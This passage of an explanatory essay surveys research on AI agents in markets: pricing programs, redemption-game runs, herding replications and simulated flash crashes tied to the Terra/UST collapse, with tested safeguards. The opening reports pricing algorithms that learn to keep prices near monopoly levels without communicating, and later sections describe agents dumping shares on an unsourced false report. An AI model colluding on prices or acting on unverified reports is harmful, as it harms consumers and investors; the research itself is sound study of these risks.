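which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the two firms act as a single monopolist. The average was about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they had no means of communicating except through their prices.

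To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in return, which made the undercutting unprofitable, and over the next few rounds both programs raised their prices back to the earlier level. The feedback was self-correcting, but it restored prices that were too high.

Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Stations that appeared to adopt it raised their margins by about 9% on average if they had competitors nearby, but not at all if they had none.

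In places with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a single adopter or a local monopolist should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs taking time to learn. But Assad and colleagues couldn't examine the software, and they may have misidentified some adopters.

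A petrol station that charges too much loses customers, so a program that learns from profit will bring the price back down. The two Amazon sellers' formulas had no such check because they responded only to a rival's price. But learning from profit doesn't protect against a run. Each UST holder who sold early in May 2022 was better off for it, so a program that learned from its own profits would have learned to sell sooner.

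Two stories about AI agents causing crashes in early 2026 circulate on software vendors' blogs. No exchange, regulator or major news organisation appears to have confirmed either one, so they do not count as evidence.

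## Do AI agents herd or run as people do?

When a large holder took UST out of Anchor in May 2022, other depositors had two reasons to follow. The holder might have known something they didn't, and the withdrawal made staying riskier even if the holder knew nothing. Herding is setting aside your own information to copy someone who may know more. Running is leaving because other people's exits make it worse to stay. Researchers have tested AI agents on both, with quite different results.

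### Why a run can be rational

Suppose a bank takes $100 from each of two depositors and buys an asset that will pay $300 in a year but fetches only $120 if the bank sells it today. Either depositor may ask for the $100 back at any time. If one does, the bank has to sell five-sixths of the asset to raise the money, and the remaining sixth pays the other depositor $50 at the end of the year. If both ask, they share the $120. Each depositor's payoff is then:

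| | The other stays | The other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $150 | $50 |
| Leave | $100 | $60 |

If the other depositor stays, staying is better by $50. If the other leaves, leaving is better by $10. The game therefore has two equilibria, in which both stay or both leave. When both leave, neither is making a mistake, although each gets $60 instead of $150.

A depositor's best choice depends on p, the chance that the other depositor leaves. Staying pays 150 − 100p dollars on average and leaving pays 100 − 40p, so leaving is better when p is above five-sixths.

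The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic for banks in 1983. Their model explains why a run can hit a bank with good assets, but not when. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) points out that any event that everyone sees and believes in could tip depositors from one equilibrium to the other, and that a bank supervisor can't measure this in advance.

### How small doubts can settle the outcome

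Later theorists found that the two equilibria can be reduced to one if depositors are slightly unsure how good the bank's asset is. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) traces the idea to Carlsson and van Damme, who showed in 1993 that small private errors in what each player sees can leave a game with only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency attacks, and Goldstein and Pauzner applied it to bank runs.

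In the example, let r be the amount each depositor gets if both stay. A depositor who stays alone gets r/3. If r is below $100, each depositor does best to leave, whatever the other does. If r is above $180, each does best to stay. Between these values, if the depositors know r exactly, they could both stay or both leave.

Now suppose each depositor has a private estimate of r that may be a little too high or too low. A depositor whose estimate is just above $100 sees about an even chance that the other's estimate is below $100, in which case the other will certainly leave. At even odds, staying is worth (r + r/3)/2, or about $67, and leaving is worth (100 + 60)/2, or $80, so this depositor leaves too. A depositor with a slightly higher estimate then has the same reason to leave, and so on up to r = $120, where staying at even odds is also worth $80.

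The same reasoning works downwards from $180, where depositors are sure to stay, and also stops at $120. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) uses this reasoning from both directions to find the single cutoff for speculators attacking a policy. In the bank example, depositors leave if their estimate is below $120 and stay if it is above. A bank with r at $110 therefore fails, even though it could have paid both depositors more than they put in.

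This answer depends on what depositors know and how they learn it. Rajan and Ruaño object that depositors in a real run get much of their information from the run itself, through other people's messages and withdrawals. Terra's depositors could all read the same ledger, so their situation was closer to the version with two equilibria, though they probably drew different conclusions from what they read.

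### AI investors in a redemption game

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from 2026, had AI agents play a larger game of this type. A fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty never do anything, and each of the other 30 is an AI agent that must either redeem its share for 1 now or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25. If W of the other agents redeem, staying pays

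2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.6, an agent that stays gets 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and about 0.79 if all 29 do. Below θ = 0.5 it should always redeem, and above about 0.77 it should always stay. In between, the right choice depends on the others.

Half of the experiments used Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Each agent keeps a score for each action in each situation and, after acting, moves that score a little towards the payoff it received. The agents trained for 500,000 rounds, usually picking the action with the higher score but sometimes trying one at random, less and less often as training continued. The other half used a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was queried separately for each investor. In each query, it got a written description of the game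 and made a single decision.

| What investors face | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| They know θ | All redeem below about 0.56, all stay above | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, split in between |
| They know θ, but the fund may fail | Heavy redemptions up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each has a precise private estimate of θ | Close to theory | Close to theory |
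| Each has a rougher private estimate | Redeem more than theory predicts | Close to theory |

In the simplest version, the Q-learning agents behaved as if each of the others were equally likely to choose either action. They all switched actions at the same value of θ in every training run. A stablecoin held by such agents would have a sharp breaking point, but its issuer could calculate it in advance.

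The agents behaved much worse when the fund could fail. Anand and colleagues changed the payout so that the fund returned its full amount with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which leaves the average the same. At θ = 0.8, with nobody redeeming, staying pays 2 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, or 1.6 on average. But each failure cuts the agent's score for staying by a tenth, so five failures in a row lower it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems, so it rarely finds out that staying usually pays. This is called the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

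At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay but later drifted back to redeeming. Slower learning delayed this drift. Smaller losses from failure also helped, and when a failed fund still returned 0.75, the agents stopped redeeming in cases where staying was always the better choice.

Anchor's deposits had similar payoffs: steady interest and some chance of losing nearly everything. Agents that had learned from many failed stablecoins would probably run even on one that could have survived. But an agent trained only on UST's record up to April 2022 would have seen 19.5% interest and one brief scare that ended well. It would have learned to stay, much like the owners of older Terra addresses, who tended to lose more. How agents affect a run therefore depends on which failures they were trained on.

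### Same model, different beliefs

The language-model agents had no such trouble with rare failures, since they compared average payoffs, but they had difficulty guessing what the others would do. To see why the agents made different choices, Anand and colleagues had another language model sort their written reasoning by what each agent believed about the others. At θ = 0.55, some agents expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all, and they stayed. Agents redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, assumed the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or prepared for the worst.

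All 30 agents had identical instructions and used the same model, with its randomness setting at zero. Tiny numerical differences between queries apparently led them to reason differently. At θ = 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 others redeem, and the agents' estimates of that threshold averaged 13.6. Their estimates were almost exactly right at the other values of θ, so the disagreement didn't come from bad arithmetic.

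This weakens the assumption that agents sharing a model will all do the same thing. It is less reassuring for a coin like UST, because each agent in the experiment chose once, without seeing anyone else leave, while Terra's depositors could decide again every hour, with the latest withdrawals on the ledger. If half of the agents holding such a coin left in the first hour, those who had stayed because they expected everyone to stay would know they had been wrong.

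Once the agents had private estimates of θ, their beliefs converged. They all assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and they worked out roughly the cutoff that theory predicts, which is about 0.57 with these numbers. If estimates are accurate to within 0.01, nobody should redeem at θ = 0.59 and everybody should at 0.56, even though the fund would still have paid 1.12 per share if they had all stayed. A Terra-like coin with such holders could show no sign of trouble until a small piece of bad news made them all redeem.

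The model may be recalling some of this from its training data. Anand and colleagues argue that the split beliefs show it wasn't reciting a known solution. That is convincing for the version without private estimates, but in the version with them, some agents explicitly recognised the textbook game. The wording also mattered, as fewer agents redeemed when a neutral description replaced the one about a fund and its investors. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money makes the model more cautious.

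The game also leaves out the feedback that made Terra's collapse a spiral. In the game, redemptions cost the fund money but don't change θ. In May 2022, each round of redemptions also lowered the price of LUNA, so θ would have been falling while the agents were deciding.

### Compared with people in a bank run

Anand and colleagues compared their agents with theory, not with people. Rajan and Ruaño used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play the depositors in a simulated bank run. They first made a small comparison with people by giving the model the choices from an earlier laboratory experiment. People in that experiment picked either a fragile bank with a high return or a safer one with a lower return, and then decided whether to withdraw early.

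The model reacted in the same direction as the people. It moved towards the safer bank as the fragile one became more vulnerable, and it withdrew early mainly when the danger was high. But its choices varied less than theirs. This is one experiment, and because Rajan and Ruaño used only first-round decisions, it can't show how the model would learn from a run.

The lack of variety could still make a run faster. In Uhlig's model of the Terra crash, holders leave one after another because each has a different threshold for leaving. If AI depositors' thresholds are closer together, more of them should leave at about the same time, and there would be less time to respond.

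### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding has a better human benchmark, an experiment with 32 finance professionals in London that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009. Hansen and Lee repeated it with 32 simulated traders in a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They ran it on four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

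The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each may receive a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. In every round, all the traders state what they would do on each signal, and then a computer picks one of them to trade. The others see the trade but not the signal behind it, and the price adjusts.

In one version, the price fully reflects the information in each trade, so copying others is never profitable. In the other, the price is set as if most trades were random, so it moves too slowly, and a trader can sometimes profit by following the crowd against a private signal.

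| Decision | People, fast price | Models, fast price | People, slow price | Models, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Ignore the signal and go with the crowd | about 5% | 0% | about 6% | 0% |
| Ignore the signal and go against the crowd | about 9% | 9.4% | about 2% | 0% |
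| Ignore the signal when there is no majority | about 5% | 0% | about 3% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The approximate figures for people come from a 2026 revision, in which Hansen and Lee used simulation to estimate the breakdown of people's decisions to ignore their signals. The models never herded in either version. Hansen and Lee conclude that trading on AI advice could reduce the number of bubbles driven by people following each other.

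The table supports a weaker conclusion. People didn't herd much either, so the largest differences between people and models are in how often they sat out or traded on only one of the signals. Hansen and Lee also call a decision "rational" when it follows the signal, even where copying would have earned more. With the slow price, copying was the better choice in about 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never copied in those cases.

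In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. But the earlier purchases were very probably based on other traders' signals. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 96 on a white signal and 83 on a blue one, so the right decision was to buy either way.

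Claude 3.7 had calculated as if nobody else had traded, as the models often did. In about 63% of their explanations in this version, they valued the asset from the private signal alone, and in fewer than 10% they mentioned the market trend or earlier trades. People also tend to favor their own information, but less strongly. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many such experiments, which found that people rely on their own information more often than is best for them.

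Hansen and Lee gave the models roles, such as a professional trader who maximises profit, but this changed little. With white and blue signals, the models did not herd often unless Hansen and Lee told them outright that it was optimal to follow the herd in buying or selling, regardless of the signal. They then herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of their decisions, and Nova Pro never did. This shows that most of the models will follow an instruction to herd, but not that they can work out when herding is optimal.

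A trading firm would have good reason to teach AI agents to copy other traders when copying is profitable. In the revision of their paper, Hansen and Lee simulated markets in which every trader did this. The price usually reached the true value faster than when traders followed only their own signals. In a few runs, however, wrong early signals started a wave of copying that left the price stuck far from the true value.

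Some of the models also became less reliable when red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 always did the opposite of what its signal implied, and Llama 3 sometimes herded. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected.

### What newer studies add

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the 2026 revision uses the same ones. Much stronger models have replaced them, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trading experiment with the newer models. Newer work on related questions is less reassuring.

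*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes agents that choose and recommend items from a shared catalogue one after another. Later agents see how many recommendations each item already has. The study compares the outcome with what happens when the agents choose independently, and concludes that the agents are prone to herding.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. They almost never share a post when 2 of 10 accounts have shared it, but they share it much more often when 20 of 100 have, even though the proportion is the same. Once the researchers measured how a single agent responds in a given setting, they could predict how far a post would spread through the network.

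These findings are compatible with Hansen and Lee's because the tasks are so different. Their traders had a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, so they could easily calculate a value and ignore everyone else. An agent deciding whether a post is worth sharing has no signal of known accuracy. A trader who follows a crowd of buyers also has to pay a higher price, but sharing a popular post carries no such penalty. A depositor judging whether a stablecoin is safe may be more like the agent deciding whether to share a post, since neither is given the odds.

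Evidence from longer market simulations is mixed. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) had recent models trade for a simulated year and tested, among other things, whether they switched to a trading style because it was popular. Overall, the models' switching only partly matched theories of how human investors behave.

When agents act alike because they share information, prices move closer to fundamental value as long as that information is accurate, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026).

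### Better reasoning and the decision to leave

Hansen and Lee's AI traders avoided herding largely because they didn't consider what other traders were doing. On 7 May 2022, an agent like that would have judged UST on its own information and ignored the billion UST withdrawn from Anchor that day. It would have helped to steady the system but would probably have lost most of its money.

An agent that reasoned better would have counted the withdrawals and worked out how many more would make staying a mistake. DeepSeek's model could already calculate that threshold almost perfectly in the redemption game. Anyone building an agent to protect their savings would want it to do both. Better reasoning may therefore end imitation for its own sake but make agents quicker to run, because leaving early is often the rational choice in a run.

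It could also prevent some runs. In the two-depositor game with $150 at stake, two agents will both stay if each trusts the other to see the advantage of staying. As θ rose in the redemption game, more of the language-model agents expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone. But this works only if waiting can lead to a good outcome. Anchor's depositors could hope for more interest, but the subsidy that paid for it was running out, and the coin's backing lost value as others left.

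An agent's payoffs may matter more than its tendency to panic. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation of the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, the same language model played depositors who had deposit insurance and depositors who, like all UST holders, had none. The uninsured depositors withdrew more than twice as often.

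## Can AI agents crash a simulated market?

In many experiments on herding and runs, an agent makes only one decision. During a crash, however, each round of trades moves the price, which affects the next round. Researchers can study this feedback in simulated markets, where they set the asset's fundamental value and so can measure how far the price is from it.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built an early open-source simulated market and ran eight traders in it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each share paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round while cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 1.40 ÷ 0.05, or $28. When trading started at $14, the price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds. When it started at $56, the price stayed far above $28. The mix of traders may explain much of this difference, because two of the eight were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic.

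Lopez-Lira also found that the agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money, and warned that agents built on similar models might respond in similar ways and make a market less stable. Two studies from 2026 quantified that risk.

### Why shared errors don't cancel out

Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. A trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps to correct the price. But traders also respond to recent trends, to commentary and to how much cash they have left. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* separates these responses from the correction by writing each agent's trade as

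c × (fundamental value − price) + remainder

where c measures how strongly the agent trades against a mispricing. The remainder is whatever the gap doesn't explain. It isn't necessarily a mistake, but on average it does nothing to bring the price back to fundamental value.

The price depends on all the agents together, so the average remainder matters more than any single one. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, which measures how widely it scatters around zero, and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' remainders. With N agents, the variance of the average is

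(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

We can split each remainder into a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a part that all the agents share, with variance ρσ². Some private parts push the price up and others push it down, so they cancel more completely as N grows. The shared part is the same for every agent, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If a thousand agents all overvalue a share by $3, their average error is still $3.

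The researchers put σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which makes ρ slightly less than half. They checked the formula for groups of up to eight, and the table extends it to larger groups.

| Agents | Variance of the average if remainders are unrelated | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

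Even an unlimited number of agents would reduce the standard deviation of the average remainder by only about 30%.

These estimates come from seven language models that each traded in 64 scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analyst opinions. Two models' remainders were more alike when the models scored higher on general tests of ability, but sharing a provider made no measurable difference. If that is right, a regulator who asks firms to buy models from different companies won't get much diversity, because the best models from each company will still tend to act alike.

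Both results are tentative. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-provider pairs, which is too few to rule out a provider effect. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their measured correlation with every other model even if they had the same underlying leanings. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which should remove some of the noise but probably not all.

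### Sound information and misleading information

The effect of agents acting alike depends on what they are all doing. The same researchers simulated a market for one stock over 100 rounds. Its fundamental value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 two-thirds of the way through. They began with traders who bought and sold at random, then replaced more and more of them with AI agents, and measured the average distance between the price and the fundamental value.

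This pricing error fell steadily as the AI agents' share rose. When AI agents made up the whole market, the error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on the general tests but had the largest error, because it traded the most cautiously when the price was wrong.

The agents saw an estimate of the fundamental value in every round, though, while real traders have to work it out, partly from each other's behaviour. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, where prices emerge from the offers buyers and sellers make to each other. Those markets settled on the competitive price less reliably than markets of people did. The improvement in pricing may therefore depend on someone supplying a good estimate of value.

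The researchers then gave every agent eight misleading comments in each round, all saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower figure. When AI agents made up the whole market, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. With ordinary mixed commentary, all of the agents' trades had pushed the price towards fundamental value. With the misleading comments, the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, so most of Sonnet's trades pushed the price away from fundamental value.

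This failure came from shared information and doesn't require a spiral. An agent that believed the comments would have valued a $120 share at about $94 and sold it at any price above that. A falling price would not have made it sell more. In the formula, the comments greatly increased the shared part of the remainder, which adding agents could not reduce.

The test was also severe, because the comments were unanimous, nobody corrected them, and no trader both knew the true value and had the money to profit from it. The researchers ran each setting with only three random seeds (different draws of the chance events), compared with five in the earlier test. Some of the correlation arose because all the agents started with the same portfolio and so tended to run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real investors hold different portfolios, although they can share other constraints.

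The simulated market cannot be used to study the effect of adding more agents, because its price moves with the average trade. If every agent sells ten shares, the price falls by the same amount whether there are ten agents or 1,000. In a real market, buyers would have to take 100 times as many shares from the larger group.

### How three models trade one position

Each extra agent adds selling pressure in the market simulated by Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* Before building the simulation, they measured how three language models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. They varied the price change over the last five minutes from −6% to +6%, and whether the agent had just bought the shares or was 3% down on them. In half the cases, the model also saw an unsourced report that the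 company was under investigation.

The report made all three models sell, and they sold everything or nearly everything they had. DeepSeek and Gemini did so every time and Luna in 77% of cases. (An alternative report of weaker earnings or a departing chief executive had much the same effect on DeepSeek and Luna.)

Without a report, the models behaved quite differently. The Luna model never traded on a price change alone. DeepSeek held at first, but if it was already losing money, it sold after large falls, doing so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was already at a loss.

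### Hundreds of agents in one market

Wang and Saxena put up to 800 such agents into a market for a share with a fixed fundamental value of $100. Each agent decided once every four minutes, the time TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading program, takes to decide. The agents bought, sold or held at random, with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured for the language model in the same situation, and didn't consult the model during the simulation. The researchers ran each setting 50 times.

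Only value traders steadily supported the price. They bought 80 shares a second for every dollar it was below $100. A program selling 200 shares a second should therefore push the price down by about $2.50, where the value traders buy everything it sells. In the simulation, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by 2.6%, very close to that prediction. Selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, about 733 a second, lowered it by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. In both cases the price recovered once the selling stopped.

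Adding 400 agents changed the average depth of the fall as follows.

| Agents in the market | After a false report | During the ten-minute sale | During the five-minute sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 copying Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 copying Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 copying DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The two sales show the effect of loop gain, which depends partly on how many shares each agent sells for every dollar the price falls. Luna's agents sold none, so 400 of them added nothing to the fall. DeepSeek's agents started to sell once the falling price put them at a loss, and their sales put other agents at a loss. Gemini's agents bought shares too, which offset some of their sales and made the loop weaker.

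The false report had almost the same effect with all three models because it didn't depend on a feedback loop. About 370 of the 400 agents received it, and together they had about 112,000 shares to sell. That is slightly fewer than in the ten-minute sale, but with DeepSeek and Gemini all the orders arrived within one four-minute round of decisions, in blocks of 300. The value traders would buy that quickly only at a much lower price. Luna's agents could cause a crash by all responding to the same news, although they never worsened a crash that someone else had started.

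Wang and Saxena call any fall of at least 5% a flash crash. By this definition, the ten-minute sale became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300. It took 800 Gemini agents to reach 92%. Much of the jump from 32% to 94%, which looks like a tipping point, comes from the 5% cutoff. When the average fall is close to 5%, a slightly deeper one pushes many runs past the cutoff. The depth of the fall grew more gradually. In the five-minute sale, 200 DeepSeek agents increased the average fall from 9.2% to 13.8%, and 800 increased it to 23.7%.

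The fall was limited because each agent had only 300 shares to sell, but the agents' investors still did badly. In the five-minute sale, DeepSeek's agents sold about two-thirds of their shares at prices at least 5% below fundamental value, leaving their investors 6.9% worse off than if they had just held the shares.

### What made the crashes better or worse

Faster agents made the crash much deeper. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute rather than every four, the price fell 35.9% instead of 17.3%. They sold more shares before the value traders had absorbed the earlier ones, and the other agents saw each new low sooner. Better hardware could therefore make the same trading behaviour more dangerous.

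Doubling the number of value traders made the market deeper, and the ten-minute sale then lowered the price by only 1.3%. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the drop to 2.2%. Few of the agents were at a loss, so they had little reason to sell, and the loop barely started.

Mixing the three models also reduced the damage in the five-minute sale from 17.3% to 12.8%, mostly because a third of the agents now copied Luna, which doesn't react to price changes. A mixture of three models that all sell after losses might not help. When the agents received the false report, the same mixture still crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because all three models responded to the news in the same direction.

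It took more agents to crash the market when each one decided at its own interval, between one and ten minutes. The false report then caused a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% of runs with 600. Splitting each sale into several smaller orders had a similar effect, but enough agents still crashed the market.

In one variation, Wang and Saxena divided the Luna agents among five types of investor by adding a sentence to the prompt. Some were long-term savers and others were momentum traders, who follow price trends. The momentum traders sold when prices fell. With this mixture, 400 Luna agents deepened the five-minute crash from 9.2% to 12.7%, and the ten-minute sale became a flash crash in every run. Luna had looked harmless mainly because of its instructions, so a supervisor who tested only the model would miss the risk.

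### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested four safeguards:

- a freeze that blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute
- hard limits that cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position
- a rule that an agent may act on a report only if a second source confirms it
- the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks

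The freeze and the limits work without the language model, so they take effect immediately. Under the US pause, the price can't move more than 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The table gives the average depth of the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | After a false report | During the ten-minute sale | During the five-minute sale |
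|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze did best overall. It limited both sales to the depth they would have had without any agents, and it stopped most of the selling after the false report. Confirming the report with a second source prevented the news-driven crash but did nothing when the agents were responding to prices. Confirmation also had to work for nearly all of the 400 agents. When it failed for half of them, the false report still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

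The US pause didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a false report and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, and the five-minute average fell along with the price, so the price didn't stay 5% below it for long enough. During the faster five-minute sale, trading paused twice per run, which helped, but the agents still made the fall deeper. This result depends on how quickly the selling arrives, so the pause wouldn't necessarily fail in every crash involving AI agents.

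The results depended heavily on what an agent does when it reaches its loss limit. In the version above, it stops trading. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss order, which sells at the same 3% loss to protect the investor from losing more. With this rule, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because the first sales pushed other agents over the limit and their sales pushed over still more. At the market's initial price impact, selling 120,000 shares at once would lower the price by $48, and the impact rose as the market became more volatile. The stop-loss rule produced by far the worst crash in the study, even though the share was worth $100 throughout.

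Agents can trigger the freeze even when nothing is wrong. In an hour with no shock, it stopped a group of 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and a group of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these false alarms and still worked nearly as well in a crash.

To test whether a freeze could trap investors in a share that really is losing value, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's fundamental value by 8%. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price a further 10 or 11% below the new value. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value, and investors did better by waiting. But the fundamental value dropped only once, whereas a UST holder forced to wait on 11 May 2022 would have watched the coin's backing keep shrinking. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a freeze would be good for holders of such a coin.

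### Nine answers per situation

These figures are imprecise because each probability that the agents used came from only nine answers by the language model. To test how much this mattered, Wang and Saxena drew new samples from those answers and repeated the simulation. The five-minute crash still deepened, with falls of between 15.8% and 18.1% for 400 DeepSeek agents. The 94% figure for the ten-minute sale was much less reliable. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 40% to 100%. With 800 Gemini agents it ranged from 0% to 100%, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gemini turns a modest sale into a crash.

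Wang and Saxena also checked whether a live model would behave like its table of probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna made 10,003 separate decisions in the ten minutes after the false report, using prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed about as often as before. They take this as a check on the feedback between sales and later decisions, but the model doesn't respond to prices, so the run supports the result about shared news. A live run with DeepSeek would test the feedback better, and they don't report one.

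The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the market's depth. In this simulated market, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which would be typical of a thinly traded stock. Wang and Saxena found that in a market ten times deeper, it took roughly ten times as many agents to cause a crash with a false report.

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) simulates rule-based traders and uses a language model only to choose their settings. Of its 500 simulated runs, 17.6% crashed. In a statistical model of those runs, lower leverage reduced the predicted crash rate to 13.6%, while less one-sided trading made almost no difference. However, the paper calculates leverage from how abruptly the price is moving, without any information about borrowing. The result may therefore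 mean only that prices tend to move abruptly before a crash, not that borrowed money amplifies crashes more than traders all selling together.

### Agents that adapt, and agents with real money

DeepSeek's simulated agents sold with the same probabilities in every fall, however badly selling had turned out before. A real agent might remember the last crash, or its owner might change its instructions. That could help if the agent learned to wait for value traders to return, but it could make a crash worse if the agent learned to sell before the others.

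*Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated markets. In some of these markets, advanced models traded among trend-followers and could adjust their strategies. Agents that increased their profits sometimes made prices more volatile. Markets with a mix of models could also swing widely without an outside shock. Adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee stability, because a strategy can profit one trader while destabilizing the market, as leaving early did in the run on UST.

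There is one large record of AI agents trading with real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 memecoins for three weeks in February and March 2026. Memecoins are tokens with no business behind them, traded mostly for fun or speculation. Each account belonged to a user, and one language model, Qwen3-235B, made the decisions for every account.

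Groups of agents often made the same trade at about the same time. On one day, 1,544 agents bought the same token within an hour, and the agents' portfolios became more similar over the three weeks. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes. But the agents carried out about 300,000 transactions, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sellers in that time may be ordinary activity. The count also doesn't show that one agent's sale caused the next. Almost 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, so the agents were rarely all buying or all selling at once.

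The typical account lost about half its money. The platform charged 2.3% per trade and regularly eliminated the weakest token, so the losses shouldn't be blamed on a spiral. The record does confirm the simulations' assumption that thousands of agents running on one model can end up in the same trade.

Agents can also act alike because of how a platform displays assets. A later platform from the same laboratory listed the three tradeable assets that had risen the most. Agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were otherwise very similar. A developer could redirect many agents' money by changing the length of that list, without telling them anything new about the assets.

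### An asset whose backing depends on its own price

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market and the one in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the agents' trades can't change the asset's fundamental value. Prices can therefore recover, either because agents see that the asset is trading below that value and buy it, or because value traders do. UST, by contrast, depended on LUNA, whose value fell as holders got out of UST.

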